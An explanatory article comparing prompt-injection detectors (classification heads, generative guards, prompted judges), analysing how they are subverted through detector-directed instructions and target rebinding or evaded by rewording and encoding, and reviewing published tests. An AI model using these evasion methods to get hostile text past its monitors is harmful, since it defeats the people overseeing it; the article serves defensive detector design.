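# Classification heads and text-generating models as detectors of adversarial prompts

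## What a detector does and how an attacker can defeat it

A prompt-attack detector is a model that screens text for adversarial prompts before a large language model acts on it. Developers place detectors in front of chatbots, question-answering systems that search a document store, and agents. An agent is a program in which a language model calls tools, such as a mail client or a browser, and uses the results to continue its work. The detector scores each incoming text, and the application blocks the text or passes it on according to the score. The language model or agent behind the detector is the target model.

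Detectors exist because applications join the developer's instructions and outside text into one string, and language models cannot reliably distinguish the developer's instructions from instructions in the outside text. In August 2026, OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, published the third version of its top-ten list for language-model applications. Prompt injection ranked first for the third year in a row, although the number of recorded incidents is fairly low, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

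Some detectors end in a classification head, a small trained layer that turns the model's internal state into one score per class and can output nothing else. Others are language models that write their verdict as text. A model that writes its verdict may be open to the attack it screens for, because the screened text can contain a hidden instruction about what to write. This gives engineers a plausible reason to prefer the head, but the reason needs closer examination because detectors with heads usually differ from those without them in several other ways.

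### Injection and jailbreak

The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines prompt injection as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt from a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani et al., 2025) gives a harmless example. A developer's prompt asks for a concise summary of a passage, which is the Declaration of Independence with an extra sentence at the end that tells the model to drop its earlier instruction and output the word "Injected". The model outputs only that word. The same mechanism would cause harm if the extra sentence told an email assistant to send spam.

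This is an indirect injection, because the instruction arrives inside material from a third party and the user is the victim. *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from a direct injection, in which the user is the attacker. For example, someone who tells a translation app to forget the translation and write a limerick is attempting a direct injection.

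A jailbreak targets the restrictions that developers place on a model's output. Suppose a company has trained its chatbot not to insult people. A user asks the chatbot to play a foul-tempered pirate, then asks the pirate for an opinion of the user's singing. If the chatbot responds with insults, the role-play has worked as a jailbreak, even though there was no application prompt to override. Jacob and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks from injections because a jailbreak doesn't have to override an application's prompt, and the output of an injection doesn't have to be harmful. An injected passage can also contain a jailbreak.

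Developers disagree about which of these a detector should flag, and this affects every comparison between detectors. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a widely used detector, gives injections and jailbreaks the same label, "malicious". Jacob and colleagues count an ordinary chat message as benign by definition, because there is no application prompt to subvert. A detector that flagged the pirate request would therefore be correct by Meta's standard, but Jacob and colleagues would count the flag as a false alarm.

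### From a web page to a score

Suppose an employee asks an office assistant where to buy printer paper, and the assistant's search system retrieves a supplier's web page. Before adding the page to the target model's prompt, the application sends it to the detector.

The detector's software first splits the page into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The layers of a neural network then compute a hidden state for each token, a long list of numbers that represents the token in its context. In an encoder, each hidden state depends on the tokens to both sides. In a decoder, the design behind most chatbots, it depends only on the tokens up to that point. A decoder uses the last hidden state to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, the software picks a token, appends it and repeats the step. Both designs start with general training on large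 amounts of text. Fine-tuning is further training on examples of a particular task, here texts labeled "attack" or "benign".

Prompt Guard 2 takes at most 512 tokens at once, so its model card, Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, recommends splitting longer inputs into segments and scanning them in parallel. A supplier's page of 2,000 tokens needs at least four segments.

The detector outputs a score, typically a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of an attack. The application blocks a text that scores at or above a threshold and passes on a text that scores below it. The operator chooses the threshold separately from the model's training. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026), for instance, sets the threshold just above 99% of the scores for a set of benign texts, and the detector therefore flags about one in a hundred similar texts. If the supplier's page scores below the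 threshold, the target model receives it in full, and the detector plays no further part.

### Counting the errors

A detector's false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of attacks it passes, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign texts it flags. Both rates depend on the detector's threshold, as a hypothetical day's traffic of 10,000 benign pages and 100 attacks shows.

| Threshold | Attacks flagged | Attacks passed | Benign pages flagged | Benign pages passed | FNR | FPR |
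|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 9,900 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 9,990 | 40% | 0.1% |

Raising the threshold removes nine in ten false alarms but lets through four times as many attacks. Which row is better depends on how much harm a false alarm does and, to a large degree, on how rare attacks are. At the lower threshold the detector raises 190 alarms, of which 100 are false. If only 10 attacks had arrived that day, the same error rates would have produced 9 correct alarms and the same 100 false ones. About eleven in twelve alarms would then be false, even with an FPR of only 1%, and operators would soon switch the detector off. Jacob and colleagues argue on these grounds for an extremely low FPR, especially where a model provider screens the traffic of all its customers, most of which is innocent conversation.

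Developers often report recall, the share of attacks that the detector flags (1 minus the FNR). A recall figure means little without the corresponding FPR. In the table, the same detector has 90% recall at 1% FPR and 60% recall at 0.1% FPR.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign text, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against FPR as the threshold changes, so it does not depend on any one threshold. Suppose three attacks score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and three benign texts score 0.4, 0.1 and 0.05. The attack scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of an attack and a benign text, so the AUROC is 0.89. But with a threshold of 0.7, the detector misses two of the three attacks. A detector with a good AUROC may have a useful threshold that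 the operator has not found.

### Three designs

A head detector takes its verdict from a classification head. One example is Prompt Guard 2, which Meta built by fine-tuning small encoders. It comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). ProtectAI's head detector is also an encoder, and it labels text as "safe" or "injection". According to Meta's documentation page *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the model outputs only labels and, unlike Meta's other guard, Llama Guard, needs no particular prompt structure, so the developer passes in the bare text.

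Generative guards, such as Llama Guard, are language models fine-tuned to answer with a safety label. Shieldstral, a more recent example with 3 billion parameters, answers with a single token, according to its technical report, *Shieldstral* (2026). OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20B is slower because it produces a long stretch of reasoning before its verdict. These models need a template, the fixed text that a developer wraps around the material to screen. Shieldstral's template has slots for an instruction about strictness, a yes-or-no safety question and the untrusted document.

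A prompted judge is a general instruction-following model prompted to classify a text as an attack or not, with no fine-tuning for the task. Biswas uses Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in this way, and Chen and colleagues use Meta's Llama3-8B-Instruct. This approach is convenient because a team that already runs such a model can turn it into a detector by writing a paragraph of instructions.

The three designs do not necessarily detect the same thing. Prompt Guard 2 should label a text malicious if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not it is harmful or likely to succeed. A generative guard with an adjustable policy checks text against whatever safety criteria its developer has written into the template. The Declaration of Independence with its extra sentence is an attack by Prompt Guard 2's standard, but a guard whose template is about hate speech would be right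 to pass it.

### Subverting a detector and evading it

If the supplier's page contains a hidden line telling the assistant to recommend this supplier above all others, the attacker who wrote it can try to get past the detector in two quite different ways.

One way to defeat a detector is to subvert it through the text it processes. The attacker can add a detector-directed instruction, a sentence that tells the detector which verdict to give. Or the attacker can confuse the detector about which text to grade, by adding lines that imitate its template and supply a harmless text in place of the real one. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) calls this second method target rebinding. The paper also quotes a warning by Llama Guard's developers that their model "may be susceptible to prompt injection attacks".

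The other is evasion, in which the attacker rewords or encodes the order until the detector scores it as benign. The page contains no instructions to the detector. For example, the hidden line might become a bland remark about which supplier offices like this one generally choose. NIST's catalogue of techniques for getting past a model's safety training includes ciphers, synonyms, split-up words and translation into less common languages, and an attacker can try all of them on a detector. Evasion works when the detector's training has not prepared it to recognise that kind of attack.

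Both failures give an attack a low score, so telling them apart takes an experiment. If adding a sentence to the end of a page lowers the score, the detector may have followed the sentence as an instruction, or the extra text may have diluted the signal from the attack. Replacing the sentence with an irrelevant one of equal length helps to separate these explanations. The two failures also need different repairs, because protecting the template against imitation does not help the detector catch attacks reworded with synonyms.

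### What the head is supposed to prevent

The claim under examination is that a classification head closes the route of subversion and leaves evasion open.

There are reasons to expect that an attacker cannot simply instruct a classification head to return a benign verdict. The head has no output vocabulary, so an attacker cannot make it write a chosen sentence. Prompt Guard 2 receives only the text to be scored, without a question or policy, so there is no template for the attacker to imitate. Its encoder was also not trained to follow instructions, so it should score a request for a benign verdict like any other text.

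Only the first of these points is about the head. Prompt Guard 2 differs from the Qwen judge in its last layer, but it also has a different backbone (the network underneath), was fine-tuned for the task, and uses no template. If the Qwen judge turns out to be easier to instruct, that comparison alone cannot show which difference is responsible. These properties can also be combined in other ways. For example, a developer can attach a head to a large decoder that has learned to follow instructions, and keep the template.

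The first point is also weaker than it looks. The attacker wants the verdict "benign", which every two-class head can give, and has no use for a detector that writes free text. A developer can also limit a language model to two answers, as Biswas does by comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" and ignoring every other word. If heads do resist instructions better, the reason must be how the network computes the score, since either design can be limited to two answers.

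A classification head scores a prompt using the features its backbone has learned to represent, so an attack that resembles ordinary prose can score about the same as ordinary prose. Meta's model card warns that adversaries may develop attacks specifically to get past the detector.

### The attacker's two goals

Getting past the detector is only half of the attacker's job. The text must also move the target model. For any one attempt,

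P(success) = P(text passes the detector) × P(text works on the target, given that it passed).

Evasion tends to raise the chance that an attack gets past the detector and lower the chance that it works on the target. The bland remark about what offices generally choose is less likely to be flagged than a blunt order, but it is also less likely to change the assistant's recommendation. In a test by Biswas, automatic rewrites that evaded Prompt Guard 2 worked on the target less than half as often as the originals. A high FNR on reworded attacks can therefore overstate the danger if nobody has checked that they still work.

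Subversion can avoid most of that drawback. In target rebinding, the attacker leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds lines after it that mislead the guard. The target model also receives those lines, and they may distract it, but the request itself is no weaker. This is the best reason to care whether an attacker can give a detector instructions, even if evasion will always be possible.

Whether an attacker can meet both goals also depends on how the detector compares with the target. An encoded instruction succeeds if the target can decode it and the detector cannot, so the attacker has an advantage when a small detector guards a much more capable model. Using a detector that resembles the target narrows this gap, but NIST cautions that detection systems may fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor.

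Finally, the attacker may get more than one try. If each new version of the page had a 15% chance of achieving both goals, and the attempts were independent, there would be about an 80% chance that at least one of ten versions succeeded. Real attempts resemble one another, so the true chance could be much lower, but an attacker who can see which versions fail can improve the next one.

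## How each design turns a text into a verdict

Suppose an application sends the supplier's page, with its hidden line, to several detectors of different designs. In each detector, a network first turns the page's n tokens into n hidden states, h₁ to hₙ. The designs differ in how they get from those states to a verdict. For the simplest designs, this step can be written in one line of algebra, which shows that a classification head and a one-word written answer are similar.

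### An encoder with a head

Chen and colleagues, who trained detectors of both kinds on the same documents, write the two formulas side by side. For a detector with a classification head, the formula is

z = W₁ᵀh₁

Here h₁ is the hidden state of the first token, and W₁ is a table of weights with two columns, one per class. In an encoder, the first token's state reflects the whole page. For each class, the software multiplies each number in h₁ by the matching weight in that class's column and adds up the results. The sum is the class's logit, a raw score that can be any number. If the hidden state has 768 numbers, a common size for small encoders, the head needs only 1,536 weights.

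A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

P(attack) = exp(z_attack) / (exp(z_attack) + exp(z_benign))

Logits of 2.0 for "attack" and 0.5 for "benign" give a score of 0.82. Logits of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same score, because the score depends only on the difference between the two logits. Chen and colleagues choose the class with the larger logit, which is equivalent to a score threshold of 0.5.

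Before training, the weights in W₁ are arbitrary. Each labeled example slightly adjusts W₁, and usually weights throughout the backbone too, until the two columns can separate the hidden states of attacks from those of benign texts. The supplier's page gets a low score if its hidden state resembles those of ordinary web pages.

### A decoder with a head

The same head can be fitted to a decoder. A decoder's first hidden state, h₁, depends only on the first token, so the developer uses the last hidden state, hₙ, instead, and the formula becomes z = W₁ᵀhₙ.

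A decoder predicts its next word from hₙ. If the developer keeps a template that asks whether the page is an attack, hₙ is the state from which the model would have predicted the first word of its answer. Fine-tuning starts from that state but may change it a great deal.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a detector of this kind that screens a chatbot's replies rather than incoming text. Astroware AI built it from a Qwen decoder with 0.8 billion parameters, replacing the layer that produces words with a linear head. The model still reads a preamble that states the safety policy. The previous version, HaloGuard 1.0, also used a template but wrote its label as text.

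A classification head can also depend on the wrong part of its input without an attacker. Lenin and colleagues built matched pairs in which the same user prompt had one safe and one unsafe reply. Their first model handled only 13.9% of these pairs correctly. That is close to the 0% a detector would get if it ignored the reply and scored only the prompt, because it would give both members of each pair the same verdict. The cause was the training data, where about 98% of the unsafe replies were harmful from the first token. The model could do well on such data by judging the prompt.

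The developers added 106,043 replies built around these failures to the training data, then averaged the weights of the old and new models. In the company's own tests, the average F1 over six benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6. (F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct, and runs here from 0 to 100.) The head was the same kind of layer before and after and had always returned a valid score, but the score didn't depend on the reply until the new data taught the model to use it.

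### Scoring two words

A generative guard or a prompted judge doesn't need an added head, because every decoder already has an output layer. This is a much larger table, W₂, with one column for each token in the vocabulary. Chen and colleagues apply it to the last hidden state and keep two of the resulting logits:

z = [W₂ᵀhₙ] for "no" and "yes"

Call the two columns u_no and u_yes. (They are rows in papers that lay the table out the other way.) The model's probability for "yes" is exp(u_yes·hₙ) divided by a sum over the whole vocabulary, and its probability for "no" has the same divisor. The label-token score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of both words, so the divisor cancels:

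score = exp(u_yes·hₙ) / (exp(u_yes·hₙ) + exp(u_no·hₙ)) = sigmoid((u_yes − u_no)·hₙ)

where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). A two-class head on the same state reduces to the same expression, with the difference between its own two columns in place of u_yes − u_no. A label-token score is therefore a linear classification head whose weights come from the model's vocabulary. A developer could copy u_yes and u_no into a two-column head, delete the rest of the output layer and call the result a classifier. It would give every text exactly the same score as before, including texts with instructions to the detector.

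Renormalising over two words also discards their combined probability. Suppose the logits for "yes" and "no" are again 2.0 and 0.5. The score is 0.82 even if the two words together hold only 3% of the probability, with about 2.5% on "yes" and about 0.5% on "no". Left to write freely, the model would then probably write something else, such as the opening of a summary of the page. To detect this, an operator must record the combined probability as well as the score.

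Fine-tuning can make such cases rare, depending on the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Chen and colleagues use the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label, computed over two classes for a detector with a head and over the whole vocabulary for a generative one. If the page in the example is an attack, the two-class loss is only 0.2, and training would change the model little. The full-vocabulary loss is 3.7, so training would push the model strongly toward "yes" and away from every other word. Shieldstral is trained with a full-vocabulary loss, but after training its software computes logits only for "yes" and "no", according to *Shieldstral*. A prompted judge has had no such training and relies on its general ability to follow the template.

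The remaining difference between the two readings is where the weights come from. The columns of a classification head were trained only to tell attacks from benign texts, while the columns for "yes" and "no" were trained to predict the next word in all sorts of text. Anything that makes "no" more likely as the next word therefore lowers a prompted judge's score. This can happen because the page is harmless or because it contains a request to answer "no".

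Some designs fit neither formula. One scores the text itself under each label, and *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) treats predicting a verdict word as a special case of that method.

### Writing the verdict out

Many guards write more than one word. The template of Qwen3Guard-Gen, a guard from Alibaba's Qwen team, contains a task definition, a safety policy, a list of categories, the conversation and the required output format. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the model writes a severity level (safe, controversial or unsafe) and a category. When it checks a chatbot's reply, it adds a line on whether the reply was a refusal. The guard in *FlexGuard* (2026) is instructed to write one or more categories and a numeric risk score, both as text.

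Each token the model writes affects the ones after it, so a model that begins with "safe" will nearly always go on to write a matching category. When the model has finished, ordinary code called a parser finds the label in the text and converts it into a decision.

The parser needs a rule for replies that don't fit the format. For *ShieldHead*, Xuan, Mao and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to label every word in a set of conversations, and they had to leave out 29 sentences because the number of labels did not match the number of words. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* counted a reply with more than one verdict as a flag in its tests of gpt-oss-safeguard.

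An attacker can exploit a careless parsing rule. If the hidden line in the supplier's page makes the guard write a paragraph about printer paper, a parser that only looks for the word "unsafe" will pass the page. A parser that blocks whenever it can't read the reply will stop the page, but it will also raise more false alarms. A classification head and a label-token score both avoid this failure because they always return a number. A team worried about parsers can therefore fix the problem without adding a head, by reading two logits from the model it already has.

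### Reasoning before the verdict

Some guards write an analysis before giving a verdict. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes this procedure for content moderation. The software combines an instruction, a policy and the content into a single prompt. The model writes a rationale to arrive at a label, and the system compares the probability of the label "violation" with a threshold.

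The model still ends by scoring a label token, but the hidden state now depends on the rationale r as well as the prompt q, so the score is P(violation | q, r). A second run on the same page may produce a different rationale and a different score. A rationale that ends by calling the page harmless also largely determines the label that follows. Scores therefore tend to bunch near 0 and 1, so moving the threshold changes fewer verdicts.

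### Five choices behind one comparison

A comparison of "a head" with "generation" usually changes several things at once, as a few detectors show.

| Detector | Output | Template | Training for the task | Backbone | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | Head | None | Fine-tuned | Small encoder | No |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | Head, one score per token | Policy preamble | Fine-tuned | Small decoder | No |
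| Qwen2.5-7B judge | Scores of two words | Yes | Prompt only | Instruction-tuned decoder | No |
| Shieldstral | Scores of two words | Yes | Fine-tuned | Decoder | No |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | Written label and category | Yes | Fine-tuned | Instruction-tuned decoder | No |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Written verdict | Yes | Fine-tuned | Instruction-tuned decoder | Yes |

Each of the five columns shows a design choice that affects resistance to hidden instructions in its own way. Prompt Guard 2 and the Qwen judge differ in four of them.

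Restricting the output to two classes removes the need for a parser, but it doesn't stop an adversarial prompt from pushing the verdict toward "benign". It can even hide the attack. An operator can see that something is wrong when a text-generating guard writes off-topic text, but a score of 0.1 caused by an attack looks the same as a score of 0.1 for a harmless prompt.

A template lets the developer state the question, describe the application and warn the model not to obey the text it is checking. This can help with sentences that are normal in one application and suspicious in another. But it also exposes the detector to a weakness that *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) describes in agents, where trusted and untrusted text pass through the same layers with no hard boundary between them. Target rebinding also depends on a template, because a detector that receives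 only the page has no developer's instructions for the page to compete with.

Fine-tuning can teach a model to treat an instruction in the text as evidence of an attack. Chen and colleagues found that this greatly improves plain detection. On documents from the question-answering collection SQuAD, a prompted Qwen2 model with 7 billion parameters detected 42.5% of the injections, while a fine-tuned Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion parameters detected about 98%. Neither model had a classification head. The smaller model had the advantage of training on documents from the same collection. On documents from a second collection, TriviaQA, it detected 97.2%, slightly less than the 99.1% detected by their fine-tuned encoder, which had a classification head.

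Fine-tuning can also cause false alarms. Neither detector flagged any clean SQuAD documents, but the encoder flagged 12.4% of clean TriviaQA documents and the small Qwen model flagged 11.1%. These figures show that differences between a fine-tuned head detector and a prompted judge mostly reflect differences in training. They don't measure resistance to instructions aimed at the detector.

A guard's abilities and tendencies depend partly on its backbone. A large decoder may recognise an attack in translation or in code that a small encoder would miss. If the decoder has also been instruction-tuned, it has been trained to follow instructions in its input. Fine-tuning it as a guard may suppress that tendency without removing it, and the extent probably depends on the amount of training, the examples and how many weights the developer updates. Plain instructions had little effect on most of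 the fine-tuned guards in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, so generating a verdict as text doesn't by itself make a guard follow instructions in the text it judges.

Writing an analysis before the verdict could make a model's detection better or worse. The model can note that the supplier's page contains an order addressed to an assistant and count that against the page. But the analysis also gives it several hundred more tokens in which it may accept the page's description of itself. If the page contains a claim that it is a test document that a security team has already approved, the model may repeat that claim in its analysis, and the verdict will then follow from the model's own text.

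### The argument for the head, premise by premise

With these choices separated, the case for the head runs as follows:

1. A classification head can output only class scores, so an attacker can't make it write a chosen reply.
2. The head's weights stay fixed while the detector runs, so a text can change the verdict only by changing the hidden state.
3. The backbone doesn't carry out instructions in the text. A request for a benign verdict affects the hidden state only as any similar string of words would.
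4. Therefore a detector-directed instruction gains the attacker nothing beyond what its wording might gain as evasion.

Premises 1 and 2 are true of every head detector, but also of a label-token score, which allows two answers and uses two fixed columns of weights. Only premise 3, which is about the backbone, can therefore make the argument favour the head.

The third premise is plausible for Prompt Guard 2, because its encoder was not trained to follow instructions. The words "classify this as benign" might still lower the model's score if such words were common in the benign training examples. But that effect would come from learned word associations rather than from following the instruction, and an attacker would have to discover it in the same way as any other evasion.

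Premise 3 fails when the head is attached to an instruction-tuned model that is given a template. Instruction training shaped hₙ to reflect what the model should write next, given all the instructions in its input. The template contains an instruction to give a verdict, and the page contains an instruction to make that verdict "benign". If the model follows the page's instruction, hₙ moves toward the states that normally come before the word "benign", and a head trained on such states will give a low score. The instruction has then worked even though premises 1 and 2 still hold, since the head has written no text and its weights haven't changed.

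The design no longer guarantees premise 3. Training might restore it, for instance with examples in which a page asks for a benign verdict and the correct label is "attack". Finding out whether that has worked for a particular detector requires a test, and the test would be the same for a guard that writes "yes" or "no".

A better argument for a trained head on such a model is that the hidden state may carry the information that a text contains an attack even when the model's behaviour doesn't reflect it. Gupta and Tembey cite an experiment by Dong and colleagues on 634 turns in which an agent had encountered an injection and a probe on its hidden states had flagged it. In 47% of those turns, the agent explicitly recognised the risk and still failed to act defensively. A head trained on labeled attacks could use that information, while the columns for "yes" and "no" in an untuned judge might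 miss it. If so, the benefit comes from what the weights learned to detect, and a guard fine-tuned to write its label could learn the same thing.

### Heads attached to a serving model

Some systems use the target model itself as the backbone. ShieldHead adds a small classifier to a chat model's last layer, next to the output layer that predicts words. As the chat model processes each token, the classifier uses the same hidden state to compute a safety score for the text so far. This takes 0.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 48 for the chat model itself.

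Xuan and colleagues chose a classification head partly because a text-generating model has to pick its label from a huge vocabulary and must follow instructions well to write exactly "safe" or "unsafe". Their experiments suggest that the hidden states already hold most of the information needed to detect harmful content. A classifier trained only on whole prompts and replies, without scores for single tokens, reached an average F1 of 76.7 on three sets of prompts, compared with 74.1 for Llama Guard 3. The full system averaged between 78.1 and 79.3, depending on the underlying chat model.

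ShieldHead's classifier can have several layers, but the equivalence with a label-token score holds only for single-layer heads. Extra layers allow a more complicated boundary between the classes, and on prompts, five layers gave an F1 almost five points higher than one. But all the layers work on a hidden state computed by the chat model, and premise 3 is in doubt here because that model is built to follow instructions. In one example from the paper, the classifier flagged the word "steal" in a user's request but not in a reply that called the act impermissible. The earlier words changed the score of a later one, which is desirable in this case but also means that an attacker who controls the earlier words has some influence over the score.

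Qwen3Guard-Stream looks similar but is a separate model from the chatbot. The application sends it the user's prompt and then each token of the chatbot's reply as it appears. One head scores the prompt at its last token, and another scores the reply token by token. Each head transforms and rescales the guard's hidden state, then applies a softmax over the three severity levels. Because the guard computes its own hidden states, an injection that has taken over the chatbot would still have to influence the guard separately, through the text it reads.

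The Qwen team released the streaming guard and the writing guard in the same three sizes, so they allow one of the closer comparisons available. The streaming guard's F1 averages about two points lower across the team's tests. On English prompts, the gap is 1.8 points for the smallest pair, 0.2 for the middle pair and 1.7 for the largest. The team attributes the difference to the streaming guard's partial view of the text and its tight time limits. The two guards also use different templates, and the tests measure ordinary accuracy, so the comparison provides little evidence about hidden instructions. It does suggest that a developer with other reasons to choose a classification head would lose only a little accuracy.

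A detector that scores every token needs a rule for combining the scores into a verdict. Qwen3Guard-Stream raises a flag only when two tokens in a row are classified as unsafe or controversial, so that a single stray score doesn't interrupt a conversation. HaloGuard 2.0 flags a reply when one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70, and the flag then stays on. *NExT-Guard* (2026) describes other streaming monitors, including Kelp and SCM, which typically places a lightweight probe on hidden states.

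To build a probe, the simplest design, a developer records the target model's activations on attacks and benign texts and trains a small classifier on them, leaving the model unchanged. PIShield, for example, applies a linear classifier to the state of the prompt's last token at one chosen layer. The calculation is nearly the same as in a decoder with a classification head, but the probe's backbone keeps all its instruction-following ability and processes the application's full prompt.

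Gupta and Tembey, of the security company Operant AI, tested how such detectors perform when the target model follows the injected instruction. They ran 2,000 attacks on each of two models, a Qwen and a Gemma, and sorted the attacks by whether the model's response followed the instruction. They then used AUROC to measure how well each detector separated each group from the same 1,000 benign texts.

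| Detector | Qwen, attack succeeded | Qwen, attack failed | Gemma, attack succeeded | Gemma, attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield (linear probe) | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Dong exposure probe (linear) | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |

PIShield was weakest on the attacks that succeeded. On Qwen, its score for these attacks was closer to chance than to a perfect ranking. One possible explanation is that obeying an instruction changes the hidden state in a way that makes the attack harder to detect. But the successful and failed attacks were different texts, so the successful ones may have been subtler. Gupta and Tembey adapted the detectors to their own prompt format, so the figures can't be used to rank the original methods.

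The exposure probe, trained to tell whether an agent has encountered an injection in its latest tool result, shows the opposite pattern. It is also a linear classifier on the target's hidden states, but it did better on successful attacks than on failed ones with both models. Attention Tracker, which has no trained head and measures how far the model's attention shifts away from the user's task, also did better on successful attacks, by a wider margin than the probe on Qwen and a similar one on Gemma. The two linear probes scored 0.637 and 0.873 on successful attacks against Qwen, a larger gap than the one between the Qwen team's streaming and writing guards on ordinary prompts, although the measures are not the same. A detector's performance seems to depend more on what its head learned to detect, and from which hidden states, than on its having a head.

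## Can instructions in the text sway the detector?

Lakera, a security company, argues that prompt injection can work on a language model acting as a judge in much the same way as on the model it protects. It says a purpose-built classifier avoids this problem because it doesn't follow instructions. Lakera sells a classifier-based defence, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and its article gives no test data. Lakera also cites as an advantage that classifiers give the same text the same verdict every time, but so does a judge whose software compares the scores the model assigns to "yes" and "no" instead of sampling a reply.

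### Adding a sentence to known attacks

A basic test needs only a set of known attacks and a fixed threshold. The tester scores each attack, appends an instruction addressed to the detector, such as a request for a benign verdict, and scores it again. An attack whose score drops below the threshold is newly missed, and one whose score rises above it is newly caught. The tester should count both, because they can cancel out. If the instruction hid 40 attacks and exposed 40 others, the false-negative rate would stay the same, but an attacker who added the instruction only to the 40 it hides would get 40 more attacks past the detector.

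An instruction added to a text can change a detector's score because the detector obeys it, because the extra words dilute the rest of the text, or because the detector reacts to the instruction's vocabulary. Each cause would produce a different pattern of scores. To check for an effect of vocabulary, the tester needs to try more than one sentence of the same length in place of the instruction. Detectors with classification heads, tested on the same texts, provide a control.

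| Added sentence | If the detector follows instructions | If it reacts to injection-like wording | If extra text dilutes the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a benign verdict | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Asks for an attack verdict | Rises | Rises | Falls |
| Irrelevant | Little change | Little change | Falls |

Hardly any attacker would ask for an attack verdict, but the request is useful in a test. If a request for "attack" raises the score and a request for "benign" lowers it, dilution can't explain the difference.

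The tester should also add the sentence to benign texts, since a detector that flags everything containing it has not become better at finding attacks. The tester should send the altered attacks to the target model too, in case the added sentence makes it less likely to follow the attacker's instruction.

### A judge and two encoders

Biswas ran the basic version of this test on about 210 attacks. Each was a short email or table with an instruction at the end. Sixty of the instructions inserted scams or misinformation, and 150 changed the form of the output, for example by turning it into emoji or another language. In an added sentence, Biswas told the classifier that the content was verified safe and asked it to answer "No". The prompted judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and two encoders with classification heads served as controls.

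| Detector | FNR before | FNR after | Newly missed | Newly caught | Mean score before | Mean score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B judge | 70.8% | 80.9% | 31 | 10 | 0.049 | 0.017 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 55.7% | 4.3% | 0 | 108 | 0.029 | 0.353 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 68.1% | 18.6% | 0 | 104 | 0.176 | 0.666 |

The ten-point rise in the judge's FNR is substantial because the judge caught few attacks to begin with. The rates and counts imply that it originally caught 61 of 209 attacks, then missed about half of those 61 when the sentence was added. Chance is an unlikely explanation. If the sentence were equally likely to flip a verdict either way, a split at least as uneven as 31 to 10 would occur about once in 700 tests, assuming that the attacks are independent.

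The judge generated no text in this test, since Biswas read only its label-token score. Limiting the output to two answers, as a classification head does, therefore did not protect the judge.

With the added sentence, neither encoder missed an attack it had caught before, and Prompt Guard 2 caught 108 of the 117 it had missed. Biswas says this is "not robustness". The sentence is full of commands typical of injections, and the encoders react to that wording. Their reliance on such wording also makes them miss injections in bland language. An attacker who knows that Prompt Guard 2 is the detector can leave the sentence out, which returns the miss rate to 55.7%.

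The encoders were arguably right to react to the added sentence, because text telling a classifier what to answer has no honest purpose on a web page, and Prompt Guard 2 is supposed to flag attempts to override instructions. But Biswas added the sentence only to attacks, so this test can't show how often the encoders would flag a similar sentence in harmless text, such as a quotation in an article about prompt injection.

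The size of the encoders' gain also depends on very low thresholds, 0.004 for Prompt Guard 2 and 0.028 for ProtectAI's detector. Biswas chose them to flag 1% of a set of benign prompts, but they flagged 14.5% and 39.7% of the clean emails and tables, compared with 0.1% for the judge. Even with the added sentence advertising the attack, Prompt Guard 2's mean score was only 0.353, so a threshold of 0.5 would have missed at least 29% of the attacks.

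### How much of the difference comes from the head?

Biswas's result is good evidence that a hidden instruction can sway a prompted judge, but poor evidence about classification heads, because the judge also differs from the encoders in its backbone, its template and its lack of task training. The judge has more than 80 times as many parameters as Prompt Guard 2, and Biswas ran it in four-bit precision, which compresses the model by storing each weight less exactly.

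The added sentence was also written for the judge. It asks for "No", which is one of the two answers the judge's template allows but is not a label of ProtectAI's detector, an encoder that labels text "safe" or "injection". Biswas tried only this sentence, in one position. A fair test of the detector would at least ask for "safe", and would preferably try several wordings and positions.

The test also lacked a control in which an irrelevant sentence was added. Biswas reports a median length of 19 tokens for the indirect set, so the added sentence may have been as long as the original text. It could have caused some of the judge's 31 losses simply by diluting the signal. On a supplier's page of 2,000 tokens, an added sentence might dilute the judge's signal and trigger the encoders much less. Biswas labels the comparison exploratory and says it needs replication.

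The comparison lacks a fine-tuned generative guard. In *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, plain instructions had little effect on most such guards, which suggests that the judge's lack of task training explains a good part of its weakness. A developer could test this by fine-tuning one instruction-tuned decoder twice on the same labeled attacks with the same template, once with a classification head and once to generate a label token. The developer would then add the same sentences to the inputs of both versions and of the original model, used as a prompted judge. If the two fine-tuned versions resisted equally well and the judge did not, fine-tuning would explain the resistance.

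### Stock injections against GuardrailAgent

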